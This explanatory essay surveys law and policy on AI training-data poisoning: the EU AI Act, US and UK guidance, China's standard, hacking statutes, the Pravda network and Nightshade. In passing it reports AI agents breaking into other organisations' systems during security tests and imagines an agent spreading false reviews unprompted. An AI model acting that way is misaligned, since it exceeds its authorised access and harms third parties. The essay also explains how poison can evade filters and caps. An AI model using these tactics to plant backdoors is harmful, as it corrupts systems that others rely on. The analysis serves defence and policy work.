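Article 15(5), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, must take measures "where appropriate" to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components, such as a language model from another company.

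In principle, the Act covers attacks that add more poison than a filter can stop. A filter alone would cover only prevention and detection. To "respond to" and "resolve" an attack, the provider also needs a way to deal with poison that got through. Article 15(4) mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, and such a plan could include keeping a clean checkpoint. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

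How much the provider has to do depends on the words "where appropriate". The Act also requires security measures to suit the circumstances and the risks, which the law firm Lewis Silkin, in *AI contracts*, describes as an element of proportionality. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications and retrains it every month on ratings from employers. An attacker opens one employer account and submits thousands of ratings that favour any CV containing a certain phrase. The company's filter catches 90% of them, but enough get through to plant a backdoor. A regulator could argue that a cap on ratings per account would have cost little and was therefore appropriate. The company could answer that a cap would have discarded most of what its largest customers submit. The Act doesn't specify a catch rate, number of samples or length of attack that would settle the argument. For most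 Annex III uses, the provider is the first to judge what is appropriate, because it assesses its own system before putting it on the market.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is unclear too. The attacker in this example had permission to submit ratings, and a website owner needs no permission to publish a false page. A court would probably count both as unauthorised, since the same paragraph names data poisoning, but a company could dispute that.

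Providers must also declare their system's accuracy in its instructions for use. This may expose an attack that lowers the system's overall quality, but a backdoor hardly changes measured accuracy.

Article 10 deals with training data more generally and doesn't mention poisoning. Providers of high-risk systems need procedures to establish where their data came from and to clean it, and the data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". A false label is an error, so a provider has to look for it. But poison can also consist of correctly labelled samples, like the photographs of cats in hats, so training on an error-free dataset could still create a backdoor.

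### Fines, dates and late standards

Breaking these rules can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies.

The rules were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I, but a 2026 amending law, the Omnibus, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. New systems are covered regardless of when the attacker planted the poison, so a provider that launches a product in 2028 using web pages from 2026 has to deal with any poison in those pages.

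Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A provider that follows an officially approved standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, including one on cybersecurity. The bodies missed the original 2025 deadline, which was one of the main reasons for postponing the rules. Article 15(2) also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness, so numerical tests may come later. Without them, providers and regulators have no shared way to decide whether a defence against poisoning is good enough.

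### General-purpose models

Article 15 applies to the finished high-risk system, but many of the attacks described earlier target the underlying language model. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can't inspect the pretraining data, so it depends on what the model's developer did to prevent poisoning and what the developer is willing to disclose.

Since August 2025, the Act has placed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. They must tell companies that build on a model what type of data it was trained on, where the data came from and how they curated it. The documentation they keep for regulators must also describe any measures for detecting unsuitable sources. They must publish a summary of the training content. The Act exempts some openly released models from the documentation duties but not from the public summary. A developer can meet these disclosure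 duties without finding any poisoned data.

Article 55 adds a security duty for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. For the largest model in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, this gives

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²²,

or about 500 times less than the threshold. A company could therefore release a model of that size without coming under Article 55, unless the Commission designated the model for other reasons.

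Developers of models above the threshold must provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. An attacker who only publishes web pages does not break into either, so it is unclear whether this duty requires any defence against him. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office. The reporting duty would cover a backdoor only after someone had noticed its effects.

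### American guidance

In May 2025 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK jointly issued *AI Data Security* (2025). The guidance is voluntary, and in its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

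In the guidance, the agencies recommend filters but call filtering a "best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe precise methods. They write that model developers would ideally describe their filters and provide evidence, such as test results, that the filters work. They also suggest that customers ask for a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. A supplier could truthfully sign such a certificate for a dataset with 250 undetected poisoned documents.

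The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check crawled web pages not to use them until some infrastructure for establishing trust exists. Following this advice would protect a developer against an attacker with any number of pages, but the developer would lose most of the text on which language models usually train.

For crawled data, they also adopt Carlini and colleagues' suggestion of accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. They don't discuss how cheaply one attacker can create many sites.

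The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples if there are few of them. This can work against attacks on a model's overall quality, but it is doubtful advice against backdoors, because the added data may not weaken them and may even strengthen them.

A patient attacker could also benefit from the guidance's advice on monitoring a model in use. According to that advice, gradual changes in performance are more likely to come from data drift, meaning ordinary changes in the world, while abrupt changes are more likely to indicate an attack. This may be true on average, but a slow attack, like the one on 24 monthly models described earlier, might cause only gradual changes, which an operator following the advice might attribute to drift.

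The guidance's most useful recommendation for recovery is a signed provenance database that nobody can secretly change. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should stop and audit the data. These records would also help developers trace poison to its source later. The guidance has much less on how to repair a model that has already learned from poisoned data.

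The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), that finding poison in a large training corpus "may be very difficult". Filters work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data, and worse against stealthy attacks. Vassilev and colleagues call the results on certified defences encouraging, but list applying them to very large models as a remaining challenge. More generally, they describe designing defences as "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process".

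In one real case in the taxonomy, attackers sent millions of emails around 2016 to try to poison Gmail's spam filter so that it would let their other malicious messages through. All three systems in the taxonomy's real-world examples (Gmail's filter, Microsoft's Tay chatbot and the malware-detection service VirusTotal) kept learning from new data.

Since a filter may fail, Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating the model as untrusted and designing the application to limit what an attacker can do through its output. For example, a bank could let a model draft a payment but require a person to approve it. The model would still be poisoned, but a backdoor alone couldn't move the money. This, too, is voluntary advice. The taxonomy sets no legal standard and deliberately makes no recommendation about how much risk is acceptable.

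### The US defence act of 2026

Congress has gone further for military AI. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework must cover supply-chain risks, including data poisoning, as well as tampering, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The section defines an AI system to include the data used to develop it, so the framework can cover training data as well as finished models.

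The Secretary must then change the department's procurement rules to require contractors to follow the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that the department is also to build the framework into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a scheme for assessing defence contractors. Contractors therefore have no duties under Section 1513 until the department writes them into its rules or contracts. The act set a June 2026 deadline for a progress report to Congress, but no deadline for finishing the framework.

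Section 1513 doesn't specify how strong the defences must be. The strictest requirements are for the most capable systems, and the department has to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slower development. The implementation plan must include ways to measure progress and effectiveness, which could lead to a numerical test of resistance to poisoning, but Congress didn't require one.

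Section 1512, also reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Secretary 180 days to adopt a wider security policy for military AI. Its list of threats includes model tampering and supply-chain attacks but doesn't name data poisoning. The policy must set standards for testing and auditing systems to protect them from corruption. Another part of the act, summarised in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), requires the head of the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by other countries.

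Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) argues that Sections 1512 and 1513 could help protect against both outsiders and insiders who poison training data to make a military model depart from its commanders' intentions. Background checks and access controls can stop an insider from altering a dataset, but they don't stop an outsider from publishing poisoned data on the open web.

### A lapsed bill and a disclosure law

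The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a Senate bill by Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, would have applied beyond defence. It would have extended the government's vulnerability databases to AI and set up an NSA centre to study attacks such as data poisoning. It would also have created a database for voluntary reports of AI security incidents, which could have helped one developer find poison that another had already discovered. But the bill would not have required companies to screen their data, and it lapsed in January 2025 when that Congress ended.

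California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It applies to systems available to Californians and released or substantially changed since 2022. The summary must include the data's sources or owners, when the developer collected the data, and whether the developer cleaned or modified it. The law exempts some systems, including those whose sole purpose is security.

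The law doesn't mention poisoning, and a summary is too coarse to reveal 250 poisoned documents. The summary could still help after someone exposes a malicious website, because customers could check whether a model's developer had used that kind of source in the relevant years. But an attacker could also use it to choose where to publish. Precise lists of pages would make tracing easier but would also be more useful to attackers, so a developer might reasonably share them only with regulators or affected customers.

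### The UK code of practice

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, is voluntary, but it deals more directly than the American guidance with poison that gets past a filter. It warns that developers who train on public data may discover poison only after training, if at all. The code therefore asks them to record where the data came from and how they obtained it. For scraped pages, the record should include the web address and the date and time of collection, so that a developer who hears of an attack can check whether its data included the poisoned pages.

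Under the code, operators should also adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI and be able to restore a known good state. The code recommends monitoring a system's behaviour over time for signs of poisoning. These measures cover tracing, rollback and some detection. They don't give developers a way to recognise a good state, and a checkpoint that passes ordinary tests may still have a backdoor.

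ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is also voluntary, but a customer can require it in a contract. Following it doesn't give a provider the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a standard approved under the EU AI Act.

### China's numerical limit

China has a more measurable national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, according to CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The catalogue page *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists the standard as "recommended", so it is not mandatory. Separate rules from 2023 do require providers of services to the public to use lawful data sources and take effective measures to improve data quality.

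A draft of the standard, translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, required providers to assess each source before collecting data from it and barred them from collecting from any source with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" information. A summary of the final standard by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions also gives a 5% limit but applies it to the whole training set, so the per-source limit is certain only for the draft.

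Either version would do little against a backdoor. The limits cover illegal and unhealthy content, but poison can be gibberish or an ordinary answer to an ordinary question. Even if an assessor recognised every poisoned page and counted it as unhealthy, an attacker could stay within the draft's limit by diluting the poison. A site with 250 poisoned pages and 4,750 harmless ones is exactly 5% poisoned, so it would pass. This takes 20 times as many pages, but the attacker can copy the harmless ones or have a language model write them.

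A limit on the whole training set is weaker still. In a corpus of 155 million documents, a 5% limit would allow 7.75 million, which is 31,000 times the 250 that the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments needed. Random inspection doesn't help much either. Inspectors who read 4,000 documents would have about a 0.6% chance of seeing any of 250 poisoned ones.

It is also uncertain how strictly the authorities will apply the standard. In its introduction to the translation, CSET cites fierce competition and rapid releases in the Chinese AI industry, and says it is unclear whether the more demanding measures can be enforced.

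### Flexible or measurable duties

The table compares the main European, American and British texts. It leaves out the Chinese standard because its numerical limit concerns illegal content.

| Text | Legal status | Prevention and detection | Recovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 | Where appropriate | Where appropriate | Accuracy, in the instructions for use |
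| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | "Adequate" security for the largest models | Reports of serious incidents for the largest models | Public summary of training content |
| US defence act, Section 1513 | Binding on contractors once in rules or contracts | Poisoning as a supply-chain risk | Incident reporting | To the department |
| Joint guidance of May 2025 | Voluntary | Filters, hashes, monitoring | Mainly tracing | Certificates for customers |
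| California's AB 2013 | Binding | None | None | Public summary of training data |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Threat analysis, monitoring | Restoring a known good state | Records of public data |

Lawmakers have practical reasons to use words like "appropriate". A voice assistant and a system that screens asylum claims don't need the same protection, and a defence that works for one may be useless for the other. A law that required hundreds of voting models might suit a small classifier but would make a large language model unusable. A specific rule could also go out of date quickly. If lawmakers had set a limit on the percentage of poisoned data a few years ago, it would have been undermined by experiments showing that a fixed number of documents can be enough to poison a model.

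A legally required catch rate would also have problems. Even the best detector in Furukawa and Oprea's test missed most of the poison, so no method they tried could have met a minimum of 99%. Developers might respond to such a minimum by testing their filters only on crude poison. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the field lacks reliable benchmarks and that results from different papers often can't be compared. A regulator would need a reliable benchmark to enforce a minimum fairly.

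Some legal scholars think flexible terms such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art" can be made more precise without fixed numbers. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for whether protection meets these standards, and criteria for adjusting controls to the level of risk. Under such tests, a developer would at least have to explain why it chose a filter over a cap on data from each source.

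Under flexible duties, a developer can't know in advance whether it has done enough, and a customer can't compare two products. In *Article 15*, the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS separates evidence of compliance that has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the provider has run and recorded robustness tests, from evidence that needs judgement in context, such as whether the cybersecurity protections are strong. A provider could pass every yes-or-no check with a filter that an attacker can overwhelm by submitting ten times as many samples.

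Measurable duties might also lead developers to adopt better methods. Vassilev and colleagues note that industries such as avionics use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system behaves as intended, mainly where regulations require it. It is too expensive for companies to adopt widely by choice. Companies may also be slow to adopt certified defences against poisoning unless required to, because these defences need more computing power, reduce accuracy and protect against attacks that most customers never see.

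A regulator could require developers to measure their defences without setting one pass mark for everyone. Each developer would state which attack budget each defence limits and how much of it the defence tolerates, such as "220 hostile accounts" or "eight months of poisoning", and support this with a proof or a test. To test a filter, an independent tester could plant 300 harmless documents designed to imitate poison. If the filter caught all 300, the tester could be about 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of documents like these, because a filter with a 99% catch rate would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time. By the formula from the first section, at a 99% catch rate an attacker would have to submit about 25,000 documents to plant a backdoor that needs 250.

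The phrase "documents like these" is a serious limitation, because a real attacker will look for designs the tester didn't try. The tester would need to know how the filter works and try to defeat it, as Vassilev and colleagues recommend for any new defence. Recovery is easier to measure, because a tester can name a website and time how long the developer takes to find every sample from it and produce a model trained without them. The developer should probably give the filter results to the regulator in confidence, because an attacker could use a published tolerance to work out how many documents to submit.

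## What the law can do to people who poison data

After a developer withstands one attack, the attacker can try again. Prosecutors, courts and governments can make another attempt riskier. But the main computer-crime laws date from before developers trained large models on the public web, and they mostly punish people for breaking into or damaging other people's computers.

Whether someone commits a crime by trying to plant a backdoor can depend on how they do it. An intruder might steal an employee's password and change labels in a company's training set, which is a crime in most countries. A rater might open 500 accounts on the company's chatbot and send false ratings of its answers. A publisher might put false pages on his own website and wait for crawlers to collect them, which may not be a crime.

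### The American hacking law

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) examines how two of its provisions apply to attacks on machine learning. One forbids people to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what they are authorised to do. The other forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command". Damage includes impairing the integrity of data or a program. Victims can also sue under the act.

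The intruder probably violates both. He got past a password to reach the data, and he changed records that belong to someone else.

The rater's case is harder. In 2020, American courts disagreed about whether someone with a valid account breaks the access rule by using the account for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court took the narrower view a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had taken money to search a police database, but he had permission to use the database, so he had not exceeded his access. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) explains the court's test as whether a technological gate was open or closed. The court did not decide whether a contract can also close a gate. A rater who creates accounts on a public sign-up page and submits false ratings has probably gone through an open gate.

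The rule against damage fits the rater better. Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that poisoning a system through its feedback channel very likely impairs its integrity, and that the messages probably count as code or commands. The nearest precedent they cite is *Pulte Homes*, a 2011 case in which an appeal court let a housebuilder pursue a damage claim against a union whose supporters had flooded the company with calls and emails. That flood kept staff from using their phones and email, but a chatbot keeps working after it receives 500 false ratings. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that learning something false impairs a model's integrity.

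The publisher's server transmits his page, but only when a crawler requests it, and the crawler stores an accurate copy. Any damage comes much later, after someone has archived the page and a developer has selected, filtered and trained on it. The prosecutor would have to prove that the publisher intended to damage a computer and that his page did so. A developer that collects public pages without asking would also struggle to argue that this one arrived without authorisation.

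### British and European law

Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knowing it is unauthorised and intending to impair a program or the reliability of data. The offence also covers people who are reckless about causing such impairment. The maximum sentence is ten years. The offence fits poisoning well because it covers reliability, and a poisoned dataset can be complete and available but unreliable.

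The rater's guilt would depend on whether the company had consented to his ratings. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server consents to ordinary email but not to email sent to disrupt the system. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company consents to honest ratings, including mistaken ones, but not to ratings meant to corrupt its model. The publisher is again harder to convict. The statute covers people who cause an act as well as those who do it, so a prosecutor could argue that he caused the crawler to store his page. But the crawler's owner had authorised it to store whatever it found.

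The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 and the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems both require countries to criminalise data interference, which they define as damaging, deleting, deteriorating, altering or suppressing data without right. This definition doesn't include adding data. A separate offence, system interference, does cover "inputting" data, but only if it seriously disrupts the system. The rater's 500 new records leave every old record intact and the chatbot keeps running, so neither offence seems to apply. A prosecutor could argue that training on those records alters the model, which is also stored data, but this argument seems to be untested.

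The table gives a rough assessment of the three acts under each set of rules.

| Act | US | UK | EU and Council of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a dataset | Clear offence | Clear offence | Clear offence |
| False data through fake accounts | Probably damage, probably not illegal access | Likely offence if the company's consent doesn't cover it | Uncertain, because adding data isn't on the list |
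| False pages on one's own site | Very doubtful | Doubtful | Very doubtful |

There appears to be no reported conviction or judgment for poisoning an AI model's training data from outside. The closest cases involve people with physical or inside access. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sued a former intern for sabotaging the training of its models and sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). In an earlier Chinese case, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into air-quality monitors to make them report cleaner air. A court convicted them of damaging a computer information system, even though the computers had correctly recorded what the blocked sensors measured. That reasoning could help a prosecutor argue that false input counts as damage.

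### Lawsuits and competition law

A company could sue the rater for breaking its terms of service, and the cost of retraining could make the damages large. It usually has no contract with the publisher, so it can't sue the publisher for breach. Customers of a poisoned model are more likely to claim against their supplier than against the attacker. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* advises them to negotiate warranties of data integrity and to settle in the contract who pays for harm. These terms determine whether the customer or the supplier bears the loss, but they don't make the attacker pay.

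Competition law can apply to data poisoning even without unauthorised access to a computer. China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, forbids businesses from promoting products deceptively or helping others do so with fake transactions or reviews. An agency that fills the web with false product claims for chatbots to repeat might break this law. China's Ministry of State Security also publicly warned about poisoned training data in August 2025, but the warning didn't create an offence.

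### The Pravda network

The best-documented suspected case of data poisoning involves only publishing. The Pravda network republishes Russian state media and posts from Telegram, a messaging service, on more than 150 websites in more than 80 languages, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). DFRLab is the digital forensics group of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and traced it to Tigerweb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

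Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, and tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. They asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways, which gave 450 answers. The Decoder reports that the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear response in 18.2%. United24 Media reports that seven of the ten cited Pravda articles.

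A later audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. On 22 April 2025, its researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

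The researchers attribute these citations to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. Three of their prompts concerned well-known false claims, five came from NewsGuard, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. Each prompt received 32 answers. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 12.5% of answers to the obscure prompts (20 of 160), about 9% of answers to the NewsGuard prompts (14 of 160), and none of the answers about well-known claims. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing the full set, and counting some answers as repeating a claim when the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation.

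This explains much of the gap between the two audits, but it doesn't show that nobody is trying to manipulate chatbots. The researchers expected successful manipulation to produce Pravda citations across all kinds of prompts. A sensible attacker might instead concentrate on data voids, subjects nobody else is writing about, because a few pages have more influence there. The researchers note that someone can create a data void artificially. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes data voids as possible targets for hostile states.

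### Training data or live search

Neither audit shows that the models learned anything from Pravda. Many chatbots search the web before answering, so they can repeat a page that was never in their training data. This isn't data poisoning, and a chatbot's developer can stop it by blocking the site from the chatbot's searches.

Live search probably explains much of the effect. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims on news topics in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the chatbots went from declining 31% of questions to declining none, which NewsGuard links to their use of live search. Counting only the questions they answered, the rate of false claims rose from about 26% to 35%. These claims came from many sources besides Pravda.

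Pravda pages also appear to be reaching training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is about 160 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to make models produce gibberish. But changing what a model says about a war may be much harder, and a developer's filters may remove Pravda pages that are in Common Crawl.

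DFRLab tested what Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, had memorised by giving it the opening of a known article and having it continue the text. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. The test couldn't show whether the model would memorise Pravda's articles, because most of them appeared after its training data ended in December 2023.

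### What sanctions changed

Western governments have responded to the Pravda network mainly with sanctions. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Tigerweb and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2025) lists them for taking part in coordinated information manipulation that threatens stability in Europe. The EU didn't have to show that they had broken into a computer, damaged a model or even published a particular false statement.

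According to the Kyiv Independent, this programme imposes asset freezes and travel bans on those listed and bars anyone in the EU from giving them money. These measures seem to have had little effect on publishing. DFRLab reported in April 2026 that the network was still publishing a large volume of articles and that people in the EU could easily read them. In February, 20 of the network's sites carried an apparently false story that Ukraine's president had told Belgium's prime minister the front was collapsing.

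Blocking websites has similar limits. The EU has banned RT from broadcasting since 2022, but member states have to enforce the ban, and RT has used other domains that remained available. Kateryna Aksyonova explains in Detector Media that Pravda sites carry RT's banned articles at new addresses that search engines haven't yet blocked. NewsGuard, quoted in Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, says that even if AI developers blocked all the existing Pravda domains, new ones could appear the next day. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites on Wikipedia, so the network's claims can reach a model through a site that no developer would want to block.

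Sanctions may have affected some developers more than the Pravda network itself. The developers of a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages removed all domains sanctioned under EU law from its training data, and counted the Pravda network among them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes this as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. That may overstate the law, since the EU's broadcasting ban names outlets such as RT, while the listing of Tigerweb mainly concerns money and travel. Still, an official list gives a cautious developer a reason to exclude a source without having to prove that each article is poison. This approach fails when the attacker opens a site that isn't on the list.

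### Artists and protesters

Some people poison their own work to discourage companies from taking it. The best-known tool for this is Nightshade, which Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in January 2024. It changes a picture's pixels so slightly that people hardly notice, but a model trained on such pictures learns, for example, that a dog looks like a cat. Its developers reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew for a given prompt. They proposed it as a last defence against companies that ignore requests not to collect a site's content.

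An artist who posts such a picture on her own site is in much the same legal position as the publisher of false pages. She hasn't entered anyone's computer, and the developer chose to copy her work. Supporters argue that she may do as she likes with her own picture and that a developer who respects her wishes won't be harmed. Claire Tanner and colleagues, whose argument is described in Gadget Review's *People Are Quietly Sabotaging AI Models From the Inside*, go further. They use the philosopher John Rawls's principles of justice to defend poisoning that protects rights everyone would want protected, such as fair payment for creative work.

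One objection is that the artist can't choose whose model she damages. Her altered picture may end up in a public dataset used by a university or company that never visited her site. Nightshade's developers also found that its effects spread to related subjects, so a model might get worse at drawing wolves because someone altered pictures of dogs. The law has long limited this kind of self-help. Owners may fence their land, but Iowa's highest court made a couple pay a trespasser who was shot by their hidden spring gun. Damage to an image model is much less serious than a gunshot wound, but the spring gun could hurt only people who entered the couple's property.

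An artist who poisons her pictures has a stronger case if the developer had no right to copy them. According to the TildeOpen paper, EU copyright law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights in a machine-readable form, and research organisations may do so for scientific purposes even then. If the artist reserves her rights and states on the page that her pictures will disrupt training, she has warned any developer who reads it. If she gives no warning, she may harm a company that was acting lawfully.

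The wider protest movement is harder to defend as self-protection because it protects no particular work. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who want to flood the web with misleading AI-generated content until chatbots become unreliable. According to the article, the systems most at risk may be those in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks. A protester who plants false material on Wikipedia or a programming forum also uses someone else's computers against the owner's wishes, which makes his case much more like that of the rater with 500 accounts.

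### Would a specific offence help?

*Zero Day Delivery Hacking Risks and the Use of Machine Learning* (2024), which concerns military logistics, argues that Congress should amend the CFAA to better cover the hacking of machine-learning systems. If a legislature made it a crime to publish or submit data with the intention of secretly corrupting someone else's AI system, the law's effectiveness would depend on what prosecutors could prove.

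Intent is easy to infer from some kinds of poison, since few people have an innocent reason to publish hundreds of pages that each contain the same odd phrase followed by gibberish. It is harder to infer from an article that repeats Kremlin claims, which could be meant for a chatbot, a search engine or a human reader. Pravda's sites have few human readers, and DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network aims to influence language models. But the network also brings banned Russian media to European readers, which would be reason enough to run it. Leaked plans can supply better evidence of intent. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia creates fake Wikipedia-style sites to influence AI and users* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian company. The company planned to use fake sites and copies of Wikipedia to manipulate AI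 systems.

Intent is even harder to establish if an AI agent does the poisoning. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during security tests in 2026, *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) discussed whether a company could be liable under the CFAA for an intrusion that nobody directly ordered. The same question would arise if an agent with a marketing task filled the web with false reviews without being told to.

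If the offence required harm, prosecutors would need the developer to trace a failure to particular documents, and even that might not prove that whoever published them caused it. Suppose two groups independently publish 250 poisoned documents each to plant the same backdoor, and 250 are enough. Each group can truthfully say that the backdoor would exist without its documents. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by punishing the attempt, but they would then have to punish people whose documents never affected any model.

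A law against preparing to poison data could also catch security researchers. Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that a broad reading of the CFAA mainly deters researchers, who worry about breaking a website's terms, while determined attackers ignore those terms. The law would need an exception for work like that of Carlini and colleagues, who bought expired domains to measure the danger.

A criminal conviction requires stronger proof of who was responsible than a sanctions decision does. Investigators have to connect a real person to the pages and rule out that someone else published them to frame him. VIGINUM traced a large network back to a company, but a careful attacker with 250 pages on unrelated sites would leave much less evidence.

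The main objection to criminalising false web pages is that it would restrict freedom of expression. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat false statements as generally unprotected. Many campaigners, companies and governments write web pages in the hope that chatbots will repeat their views, and an offence based on falsehood would let the authorities decide which of these pages were lies. An offence based on method, such as planting a hidden trigger or using hundreds of fake identities, would not restrict opinions. But it would not cover most of what the Pravda network does, because the network publishes ordinary-looking articles on public sites.

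An exception for artists would need similar care, because one that covered any material people publish on their own sites would also protect the Pravda network. If it covered only people's own creative works and required a visible warning, it would protect most Nightshade users without helping anyone who needs to keep the poison secret.

Even a well-drafted offence would be hard to enforce abroad. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, so an American or European indictment of Tigerweb's staff would mostly restrict their travel. The UK already has an offence of foreign interference, under the National Security Act 2023, but the police would still have to arrest suspects to enforce it. The offence can cover deliberate misrepresentation on behalf of a foreign power, even if nobody broke into a computer, and carries up to 14 years in prison.

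### When deterrence could help

Deterrence doesn't depend on the number of poisoned samples in the way that a filter or a vote does. Once an attacker can afford enough accounts to outvote honest users, another account costs him very little. The threat of punishment can make each one costly again, because every account is another chance for someone to identify him. If each has an independent chance p of leading investigators to its owner, the chance that at least one of n accounts does so is

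1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each account has a 0.5% chance of getting the attacker identified, an attacker who needs ten accounts has about a 5% chance of being identified, and one who needs 500 has about a 92% chance. Capping each source's influence therefore helps the police identify him as well as protecting the model, because it forces him to open more accounts. These figures are too high if he uses the same careful method for every account, because the accounts then tend to stay hidden or be exposed together.

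The attacker also has to care about being identified. A company that poisons a rival's product, a marketing agency that sells false reviews and an employee who changes a dataset all have money and a reputation to lose. A realistic chance of prosecution could deter them from an attack that no technical defence would have stopped. But the people behind the Pravda network kept publishing after they were named and sanctioned.
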